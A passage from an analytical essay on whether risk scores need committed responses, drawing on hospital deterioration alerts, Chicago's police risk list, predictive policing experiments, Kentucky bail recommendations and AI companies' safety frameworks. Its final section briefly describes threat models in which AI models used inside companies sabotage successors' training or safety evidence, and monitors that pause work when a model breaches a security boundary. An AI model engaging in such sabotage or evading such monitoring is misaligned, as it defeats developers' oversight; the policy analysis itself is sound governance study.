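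Kollef and colleagues had less encouraging results from a randomized trial of a similar arrangement, in which computer-generated alerts went to a rapid response team. According to Escobar, patients left hospital sooner, but deaths and admissions to intensive care did not change. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could have missed a moderate effect on deaths, but it is the closest randomized test of Kaiser's approach among these studies.

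Clinicians who use TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins, are supposed to evaluate each alert and enter a judgment. Physician's Weekly reported on a 2022 study led by Roy Adams, which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 whose sepsis the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when no one did, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent.

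Every patient in that comparison had the alert, so the study compares quick confirmation with slow or missing confirmation, not care with and without TREWS. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may wait for hours because the team is small or overwhelmed, and those patients might do worse with or without the alert. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they could not adjust for everything that slows a team down. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* nonetheless treats the result as evidence that an alert with a suitable response protocol can improve outcomes, which the study's design cannot establish.

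### NEWS2 and the alerts nobody answers

Kaiser could spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals. Many hospitals cannot afford remote nurses, and those in Britain rely on ward staff and a chart. The Royal College of Physicians developed NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which is the standard for adult patients across NHS England. Nurses give points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and for needing extra oxygen. The total determines how often they must check the patient and who must respond.

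| NEWS2 score | Minimum checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1 to 4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to check more often or call for help |
| 3 for any single measurement | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team, which reviews the patient |
| 5 or 6 | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team immediately, and a clinician skilled in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
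| 7 or more | Continuous | The nurse informs a senior doctor immediately, and a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The chart does well on the five-part test, though words such as "urgent" leave each hospital to set its own time limits and decide what happens when nobody comes. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues note in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (2016) that British hospitals must have an escalation policy based on an early warning score.

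Staff do not always follow such rules. Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated version of the original NEWS and found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. According to Escobar's summary, frequent alerts frustrated clinicians, and frontline nurses largely ignored the score. NEWS2 has a similar problem. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* cites published evidence and clinicians' experience that it produces many false positives.

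Measured response rates vary widely between systems. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomized Korean trial that let staff choose whether to act, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of 2,906 flagged patients (48 percent). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians using TREWS entered an evaluation for 89 percent of 31,591 alerts, and for 73 percent within three hours. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of Epic Sepsis Model alerts in 2023. These rates measure different responses, and entering an evaluation or acknowledging an alert is easier than treating a patient.

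The staff who ignored the Epic model had some reason to. An independent validation by Wong and colleagues in 2021 found that it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and that only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Many of the correct alerts also came too late to help. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases, but this fell to 53 percent when researchers used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, so it depended partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, which gives them a better reason to check the next alert.

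Few designers seem to plan for alert fatigue. Kwan and colleagues found that only 17 of 122 trials mentioned it in describing how the tool was designed or delivered, and those tools did not do significantly better. Reducing alarms is not enough, either. The Virginia heart ward set its trigger so that a nurse would see about one alert every three shifts, and its patients did no better. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues favor a lower threshold, which triggers more calls. They argue that simple triggers work better than adding up points if staff feel ownership of the system.

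### How much the prescribed action explains

Accuracy does not seem to be the main reason for Kaiser's better results, so a hospital may not match them just by buying a better score. Kaiser's score reached 0.82 and the Dutch emergency score reached 0.84 on the same scale, though the figures are only roughly comparable because the two scores predict different events. The Dutch physicians almost never acted on their score, even though it ranked patients well, while Kaiser appears to have saved lives with a score that missed half the cases. Good accuracy does not by itself produce a response, although the Epic model suggests that poor accuracy can ruin one.

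Extra staff are harder to rule out as an explanation. Kaiser introduced remote nurses, dedicated rapid-response nurses, training and palliative care along with its score, and any of these might have helped. A review by AHRQ, the US agency for health care research, found that all the sepsis recognition programs it examined had several components, so it is difficult to tell which component produced an effect. *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis* reports that the study with the largest reduction in hospital stay had also added a rapid response team. Another study in the same paper had such a team but a less striking result, so the team cannot be the whole explanation.

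The best evidence that the response itself matters comes from *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). One hospital used a deterioration score made by Epic, and scores that reached a set threshold triggered an alert that started a joint routine for nurses and physicians. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should have been about equally ill but did not trigger the routine. At the threshold, the routine was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the share of patients who needed an emergency team, needed intensive care or had a cardiac arrest.

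This design largely rules out the score's accuracy as an explanation, and staffing differences are unlikely to explain the result because both groups were on the same four units. However, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20 points, and the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold in a single hospital. The study also cannot separate the effect of the routine from that of the alert that started it, so an alert alone might have achieved some of the same benefit.

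The randomized trials do not settle the matter, as a comparison by design makes clear.

| Study | What staff had to do | Random assignment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL-HF | Nothing specified | Yes | No change in deaths or readmissions |
| Virginia heart ward | Assess after a sharp rise, with no mandated response | Yes | No change in serious events |
| CONCERN | Follow existing policies | Yes | Fewer deaths |
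| Kidney injury alert | Consider suggested tests | Yes | No overall change, possible harm at two hospitals |
| Kollef and colleagues | Rapid response team received alerts | Yes | Shorter stays, no change in deaths |
| Kaiser Permanente | Assigned nurses review and assess | No | Fewer deaths |
| TREWS | Evaluate each alert | No | Fewer deaths after quick confirmation |

The studies that link a prescribed action to fewer deaths were not randomized, while CONCERN reduced deaths in a randomized trial without any new instruction. A score can therefore help without a new prescribed action, and the kidney alert suggests that prompting one is not enough. Even the randomized trials are not fully comparable, because they differ in their patients, scores and available treatments. For example, heart failure patients with a high risk of dying within a year may have few options left, whereas sepsis patients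 can start antibiotics within the hour.

A prescribed action probably explains part of the difference, mainly where the hospital has an effective treatment and staff would otherwise be slow to start it. Nobody can calculate from these studies how large that part is. A hospital group could find out by giving every ward the same score and number of nurses, then randomly choosing which wards also get a named responder, a deadline and a second person to call. If deaths decreased only on those wards, neither accuracy nor staffing could explain the decrease. None of the trials described here made that comparison.

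## Police risk lists and maps that left the response to officers

Most hospital clinicians who were shown a score without an instruction carried on with the care they were already giving. Police officers who receive such a score also tend to carry on with their usual work, but that work includes stopping, questioning and arresting people. A list of names can therefore change what happens to the people on it, even if nobody has decided what the list is for.

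### Chicago's list of 426 people

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people it considered at high risk of gun violence, as victims or shooters. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot over the following year.

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had calculated the scores from arrest records. For each person, they counted how many people arrested alongside them had later become homicide victims. They also counted victims who had been arrested with any of those co-arrestees. They added up these links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which risk rose faster with each extra link. For some people with many links, the curve gave odds of dying by homicide thousands of times those of the general public. The researchers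 considered such numbers unstable, so they capped the score at "500+".

The model was thus built to predict homicide victims rather than killers. The department planned to send each district the names of the 20 highest-scoring people in its area, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. A central office then reviewed the list and changed some of the names based on its own intelligence. As a result, some people with scores similar to those on the list were left off it, which gave Saunders and colleagues a comparison group.

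Commanders got the names without specific guidance on what to do with them. Headquarters encouraged them to use the city's existing gang programs where possible, and otherwise expected them to choose suitable measures. They were supposed to answer for their choices at COMPSTAT, the regular meetings where commanders present crime figures and plans to their superiors. Of the five parts of the test, the scheme specified which result counted and who had to act, and it had a nominal check on whether they did, but it set no required action or deadline.

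The COMPSTAT presentations did not work as a check either. The researchers watched 48 of them, and in 69 percent nobody mentioned the list. In another 12.5 percent, someone mentioned it without discussing it further. In the rest, executives offered some advice, such as finding ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offenses and releasing them within hours. The researchers saw no sign that anyone followed up on this advice.

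In interviews, seven of the 22 districts reported sending officers to find listed people at home or elsewhere. Ten told officers to make contact if they noticed someone on the list, and five did some of both. One district also took part in a more definite program, in which the commander or a deputy visited listed people with a nonprofit that arranges services for former offenders. The commander or deputy warned them that they were at heightened risk of homicide. Saunders and colleagues questioned whether the pilot should count as a prevention strategy.

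Over the next year, people on the list were about as likely to be shot or killed as similar people who were not on it. They had more contact with the police and were 50 percent more likely to have at least one stop recorded on a contact card. Police were also 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting. That was the only significant difference among the study's five gun-violence outcomes, and it is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. Given the paper's standard error, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.2 and 6.7.

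The department attributed the arrests to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, they were using a list of likely victims to look for culprits. This may have helped them catch people who had shot someone, as Saunders and colleagues point out, but it did not measurably protect the people on the list. The extra street contact did not account for the arrests, which is consistent with the department's explanation. The researchers also doubted that the list had caused more shootings, but they could not rule this out, partly because the records gave a shooting date for only five of the nine arrests.

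Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list came out. But the researchers found similar falls when they reran the analysis with invented start dates in the preceding months, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

A better response could not have saved many lives with this list, because only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago during the follow-up year were on it. Chicago's pilot had both a weak score and a weak response, whereas the hospital example in which staff answered 30 percent of flags had a good score. The pilot's developers later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That version would have identified more of the people involved in violence, but it would not have helped commanders work out how to prevent it.

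### Six versions and no rules for using them

The department kept building new versions until 2019, with $3.8 million in federal grants. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The department scored everyone whom police had arrested in the four years before the calculation, whether or not they had any history of violence. A person with a gunshot wound and no arrest record got no score, because the department had no identifying number for victims.

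The department also began using the scores for other purposes. It used them to help select people for Custom Notifications, a program meant to connect people at risk with social services. District commanders could use them as one of ten criteria for an enhanced prosecution program, and from March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. Any sworn officer could look up a score, and no supervisor was assigned to check how officers used it. The county sheriff had access under a 2015 agreement, and the department had sent some scores to prosecutors, although senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access.

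With so little guidance, officers formed their own ideas of what the score meant. One district commander estimated that 95 percent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, while the department's data listed 16 percent as confirmed gang members. Several senior officers believed the models were used only for the Custom Notification program, although the department's directives also linked them to prosecution.

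Custom Notifications were the closest the department came to a prescribed response. The officer who delivered one could offer help, but under the department's order, the person who received it could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if no court had ever convicted them of anything.

When the study of version 1 came out, the department said it was already using version 5. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. The scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019. The department shut the program down on November 1, 2019, a month after its grant ended, but said it might build similar tools in future. Custom Notifications continued, with referrals from other sources.

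### Two responses to the same kind of map in Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, scored places instead of people and chose at random which districts would use the scores. The three researchers who studied the Chicago pilot also wrote *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) for RAND, a nonprofit research organization. From June to December 2012, analysts gave three districts maps divided into 400-foot squares. Orange squares had a predicted 40 to 60 percent chance of at least one property crime in the next month, and red squares had a higher chance. Three control districts kept using ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups could run extra operations on overtime, so the experiment compared the two kinds of map rather than extra policing with none.

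Under the plan, district and department leaders were to meet every month to look at the predictions and agree on how officers would respond. The meetings never took place, and the analysts did not have permission to tell district commanders how to use the maps.

Each command therefore worked out its own response. Two of the districts shared a command, which put two officers in each car, excused them from routine calls and gave them a dedicated sergeant. These officers stopped people for minor violations, checked for warrants and asked residents about recent burglaries. In the third district, officers drove alone, kept answering calls, and concentrated on truancy and drugs. The map showed where burglaries and thefts were likely, but the district's commander chose a drug strategy because he believed the drug trade was behind the district's crime.

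The officers' effort also fell, from about 1,200 hours a month across the three districts in the first three months to just over 400 a month after that. Officers went on leave, fell ill or preferred other overtime, and nobody told the researchers that the program's success was a reason for the drop.

Property crime fell by about 40 offenses per district with the predictive maps and 24 without them, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so the maps might have helped a great deal, done nothing or made things worse. RAND calculated that the experiment had a good chance of detecting a fall in crime only if it was about 30 percent or more.

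In the first four months, property crime in the two districts with dedicated cars fell by 35 percent relative to their controls, while the third district saw no significant change. This is weak evidence that the more intensive response reduced crime, because the researchers picked out this period after seeing how the hours had changed, only one command used that approach, and crime in the two groups of districts had diverged as much several times in the previous five years. Some officers who looked at a new map said they already knew where the hot spots were, and they valued the focused patrols more than the predictions.

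### Assigning the response in Philadelphia

Shreveport's commands differed in too many ways for anyone to separate the effect of the map from the effect of the response. To avoid this problem, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, assigned the response at random. Every day, software called HunchLab chose three squares, 500 feet on a side, in each police district. Of 20 districts, five had no access to the forecasts. In another five, supervisors told officers about the squares at roll call and asked them to pay attention there when they could. Five more also had a marked car that patrolled the squares and did little else, and the last five had an unmarked car that did the same.

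The property crime phase ran during the day shift for three months in the summer of 2015. The researchers then reassigned the districts at random for a violent crime phase in the evenings that winter. The table shows the change in reported crime in and immediately around the squares, relative to the control districts, with 95 percent intervals for property crime.

| Response to the forecast | Property crime | Violent crime |
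|---|---|---|
| Officers told at roll call | 11% higher (57% lower to 175% higher) | 56% higher |
| Marked car added | 31% lower (73% lower to 78% higher) | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car added | 13% higher (57% lower to 184% higher) | 4% higher |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Ratcliffe and colleagues still consider the marked-car result promising. They also found fewer property crimes in the eight hours after the marked cars left, though that difference could also be due to chance. They disregard the apparent rise in violent crime because the control districts had only 24 violent crimes in the relevant areas and hours over three months.

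The roll-call districts are the closest police equivalent to a hospital display without instructions. Awareness alone had no visible benefit there, though the intervals are too wide to rule one out. The experiment also cannot show that assigning a response is better, and an organization that commits to a response still has to choose one that works. The unmarked cars had the same assignment as the marked ones but no apparent effect on property crime. If the marked cars did reduce crime, it was probably because people could see them.

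Even a real effect of that size would be small in absolute terms. The five control districts had 68 property crimes in the relevant areas and hours, so a 31 percent reduction would prevent about 21. Five cars working for 90 days make 450 car shifts, so preventing one crime would take about 21 shifts, not counting any benefit after the cars left.

Even officers with a clear assignment did not always carry it out. Arrests took them off the street, and cars broke down. Researchers who rode along during the property crime phase found at least half of the cars in the target areas during only three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. HunchLab's developers had made the forecasts slightly random, which made them somewhat less accurate, because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same place again and again was boring. In 2018 the developers sold the software to ShotSpotter,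 which renamed it Missions.

Better predictions can still matter when the response is fixed. Saunders and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which officers made extra patrols to places chosen by either software or crime analysts. The software predicted crime better, and crime fell more where officers followed its predictions, although the software's developers co-wrote the study.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

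Kentucky added a recommendation to a score that judges already had, so researchers can estimate the effect of the recommendation alone. The state has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. By early 2011, a court officer would phone a judge within a day of an arrest to describe the case, and could mention whether the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. The judge then decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

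In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change how officers calculated the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared decisions before and after the law, using high-risk defendants as the control group.

Before the law, judges released 32 percent of defendants without money bail, although about 90 percent had low or moderate scores. Afterward, releases without money bail rose by about half among defendants with those scores. The law also required judges to consider the score, so part of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the score in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation itself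 increased releases without money bail by 30 to 40 percent among defendants near the cutoff. None of the hospital studies separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of the score as clearly.

Judges could still easily override the recommendation. They only had to give the officer a reason over the phone, and "flight risk" was enough. Albright's figures imply that they still set money bail for roughly half of the people for whom the law advised against it. Because the law recommended only release, every override was harsher than the recommendation. Albright also cites research suggesting that officials may respond to the same algorithm differently depending on a person's age or socioeconomic status, so easy overrides may affect some groups of defendants more than others.

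The effect did not last. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied the same law. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that releases without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. She told the outlet that judges were returning to their old ways. A change to Kentucky's scoring in mid-2013 might have contributed, but the decline is a reason not to judge a default by its first year.

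Albright suggests that a recommendation matters even to a judge who already knows the score because it changes who takes the blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger and lose an election, while the harm of jailing someone unnecessarily is much harder to see. If the legislature recommended release, the judge can point to the legislature. The study did not measure blame directly, but its results fit this explanation better than the idea that recommendations only provide information. A manager at an AI company who has to hold back a profitable model may need similar protection from blame, which a written rule could provide.

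The legislature also had to choose the cutoff, a decision no algorithm could make. Release was recommended for anyone scoring below 14 points on a scale up to 24. Matching what judges were already doing would have meant recommending release only for scores below 4.

When a score comes without a recommendation, judges can use it when it suits them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. Such scores remain common. Albright reports that every state uses an algorithm somewhere in its criminal justice system, and that more than 40 counties use one, the Public Safety Assessment, before trial.

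### Missing actions, harmful habits and biased scores

People who criticize Chicago's list often have different faults in mind, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

One fault was that nobody had prescribed an action. Philadelphia's roll-call districts had the same problem, as did Shreveport when its leaders did not meet. An organization can fix this by assigning a response, as Kentucky did, and checking whether people carry it out.

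Another fault was that officers without instructions contacted people they already knew and apparently searched the list for suspects. The same gap might be harmless in a different organization. A nurse with no instructions, for example, may continue a patient's usual care. But an AI company's usual work is to finish models and release them, so if a worrying test result has no response attached, the company is likely to release the model anyway. Anyone who leaves a response open should therefore consider what the recipients will do by habit.

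The score may also have been unfair. Chicago's later versions counted arrests whether or not a conviction followed, so people could score higher because of crimes that no court had found they committed. Those versions also counted arrests for violent incidents, so an arrest prompted by the list could raise a person's later score. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, objected that the databases covered more than 300,000 people, disproportionately people of color. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the demographic makeup of the people with scores matched that of arrests in the city. Whether this made the scores inaccurate depends on how much arrests reflect violence rather than where police look. Neither the inspectors nor Saunders and colleagues measured this.

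Prescribing an action for a biased score leaves the bias in place and makes people apply it more consistently. Correcting the score would not have given Chicago's commanders a prescribed action.

### When a committed response does more damage

There is a serious case for leaving the response open when the score predicts poorly or the likely response is harsh. Three of the 426 people on Chicago's first list died by homicide within a year. A visit and an offer of help might be worthwhile for all 426, because it would do little harm to the other 423. Jailing all of them for that year would take away 142 years of freedom for each life saved, even if it prevented every death. Counting nonfatal shootings strengthens the case for acting, but only about one in 15 people on the list was a victim of a shooting or was arrested for one. Saunders and colleagues write that false positives can become "a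 huge problem" once the response is invasive.

A low response rate can protect the people on a police risk list. Executives at COMPSTAT suggested finding ways to detain listed people for longer. The lack of follow-up may have spared some of them, whereas a better-run department would have done more harm by acting on the advice.

American "three strikes" laws are an example of a firm commitment to a harsh response. They require very long sentences for repeat offenders, on the theory that they will keep committing crimes at a high rate. Saunders and colleagues cite research finding that the tendency to commit crimes drops sharply with age, so the laws keep many people in prison after they have become much less dangerous. They also cite a study that linked the laws to more homicides and found no significant effect on crime rates. That study cannot prove that the laws caused the additional homicides,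 but it gives little support to the idea that a firm response must be better than a loose one.

Defaults can also change quickly. Albright describes a study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release from their algorithm. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so their removal may not explain the whole fall. Still, if recommending release can get more people out of jail in Kentucky, recommending detention could presumably keep more people in.

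Relying on officers' discretion did not reliably protect people in Chicago, because officers used the list in ways that nobody had approved and few people monitored. It took an outside inspection to establish who had access. A department that distrusts its score can avoid this by committing to limits on the score's use before it commits to an action. It could allow only voluntary offers of help, forbid the use of scores in charging decisions, and restrict access to the staff who make those offers. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended similar rules about the list's purpose and who could access it, with monitoring to enforce them, nearly three months after the department had shut the program down.

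## What AI companies' safety frameworks require at each threshold

Chicago's commanders got a list of names and almost no instructions, but the companies that build the most capable AI models have written a great deal about what they will do if a model proves dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty companies had agreed to publish one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

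METR, which compiled that list, also counts nine elements that recur in these documents. Companies set capability thresholds, protect their models' weights, add safeguards before release, and state conditions for halting release or development. They also describe how thoroughly and how often they will test, who will oversee the process, and how they will update the policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes halting development as a commitment but oversight and updates as "intentions", and it cautions that each policy is different. Two companies can therefore both have a passage on halting development but be bound to very different degrees, depending on how the passage is worded.

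### Acting, assessing and publishing

A framework can require a company to act, to assess or to publish. A duty to act changes what happens to the model, because the company must add a safeguard, delay a release or stop training. A duty to assess requires the company to judge the danger, and a duty to publish requires it to share information with outsiders. In NSW Health's policy, the emergency call after a red-zone reading is a duty to act, and the consultation after a yellow-zone reading is a duty to assess.

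Only a duty to act is a committed response. A company could meet its duties to assess a model and publish the result, then release the model regardless of what the assessment found. But a duty to publish is much easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can see whether a report came out on time, while few people outside a company can tell whether its safeguards are good enough.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

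OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens up an unprecedented route. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying these definitions in September.

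| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful security flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal |
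| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

When a model reaches the High threshold in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI requires strong security to prevent theft of the model. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before release. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehavior before using it widely inside the company. A model that reaches High only in self-improvement needs only the security controls.

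OpenAI lists the security practices it "will require", such as strict limits on access and staff on call around the clock, but its list of safeguards against misuse is only illustrative. For every plausible known route to severe harm, the company has to show that the model reliably refuses to help, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It promises to choose a measure for each safeguard and a level the safeguard must reach, but it makes those choices for each release instead of fixing them in the framework. Overall, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

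At the Critical threshold, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, even if it has no plans to release the model. After it specifies them, another passage still requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. But OpenAI writes the Critical standard itself, and nobody outside the company has to agree that it is high enough.

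OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, it instead described the required safeguards in a blog post, *Path to Astra* (2026). These safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using the model to attack well-defended systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The second requirement applies during development as well as after release.

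One of the new rules for training and testing does unusually well on the five-part test. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so nobody has to prove that the danger is real. Like the children's chart with its 30-minute limit for reaching a doctor, this rule states what happens when people run out of time. But OpenAI describes the rule as its "current implementation" and says the teams are "expected to" pause, which is weaker than saying they "must".

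OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper lists "initial guidelines" that OpenAI is still working to codify in a framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, starting with isolated environments during research and adding alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model.

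### Who can overrule OpenAI's safety advisers

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Before testing, OpenAI sets scores that would indicate that a model has reached it, but the group makes a "holistic" judgment from all the evidence. It then assesses the safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

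The group only makes recommendations, which the chief executive or a designee can approve or reject, accepting whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot delay a release by taking its time. A board committee oversees and can review these decisions, and the board may reverse them "where necessary", but the framework does not require either to approve a release beforehand.

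OpenAI's framework is clearer about who must act than many of the British hospital policies that Smith and colleagues analyzed. It specifies who decides and, for most safeguards, sets the deadline at release. It is vaguest about what action is required, because the executives who make the decision also judge what "sufficiently" means. The person who can refuse a release also has strong commercial reasons to allow it, and a board that learns of a decision afterwards is a weaker check than one that must approve it first.

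OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a separate document for legal purposes. It covers smaller disasters, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. For cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, its second and third tiers closely follow High and Critical. Its main rule is that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" until further safeguards reduce it. That rule is firm, but OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and determines what is acceptable from the tiers, the safeguards and a safety margin. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election, but its tier for that risk is exploratory, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

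### What Anthropic promises to do alone

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Its main table lists four thresholds, with separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to follow the industry recommendations, but it won't commit to them unless its competitors do the same.

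A model reaches the lowest threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), access controls, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security measures. The classifiers must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first generation. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation to the industry here too, but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

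The next threshold concerns new kinds of weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists. Anthropic "will apply" protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

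Anthropic recommends that the industry do much more at this threshold. Even attackers with plenty of money and staff should be unlikely to break the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This would probably require security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic's own minimum stays the same as for known weapons, although the danger is greater. The company may well do more than this minimum, but it has not committed to doing so.

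At the sabotage threshold, Anthropic mainly promises to publish information. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely by acting against their users. Anthropic thinks this will mostly apply, for now, to models used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Anthropic "will detail" the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage, using measures such as code review, restrictions on what models can do, and evidence that the models do not deceive people. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but, again, does not guarantee it.

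### The threshold for automated AI research

A model reaches Anthropic's highest threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as reached if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automated research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase.

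Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, AI could speed up research enormously without the company reaching the threshold by this route, provided that other factors kept the overall rate of progress from rising. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress gives less reason to expect. This reasoning is defensible, but it means the company must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and its own staff make the estimate.

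In response, Anthropic promises to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyze logs of all its critical AI development, systematically assess its models' behavior, and improve its own search for weaknesses until it outperforms the outsiders in its bounty program. It will publish the findings, and at least one outside expert will review them. Its recommendation to the industry is again stricter. Developers should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor their own staff, including the chief executive, could use a model to cause a catastrophe.

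OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a fivefold increase in speed over 2024 or research agents better than any human scientist. Anthropic's threshold could therefore come earlier, though the two companies use different baselines. But OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic could continue training while it carried out its plan.

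Anthropic promises to delay in two cases, both involving models past the AI research threshold. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. In other cases, it "would strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic has made no complete if-then commitment, in Karnofsky's sense, at the weapons or sabotage thresholds, because it has not promised to delay. The omission matters more for new kinds of weapons than for known ones. Protections against the known ones already exist and the company promises to maintain them, but protections against new kinds have to cover more uses and resist stronger attackers.

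### Anthropic's deadlines for publishing

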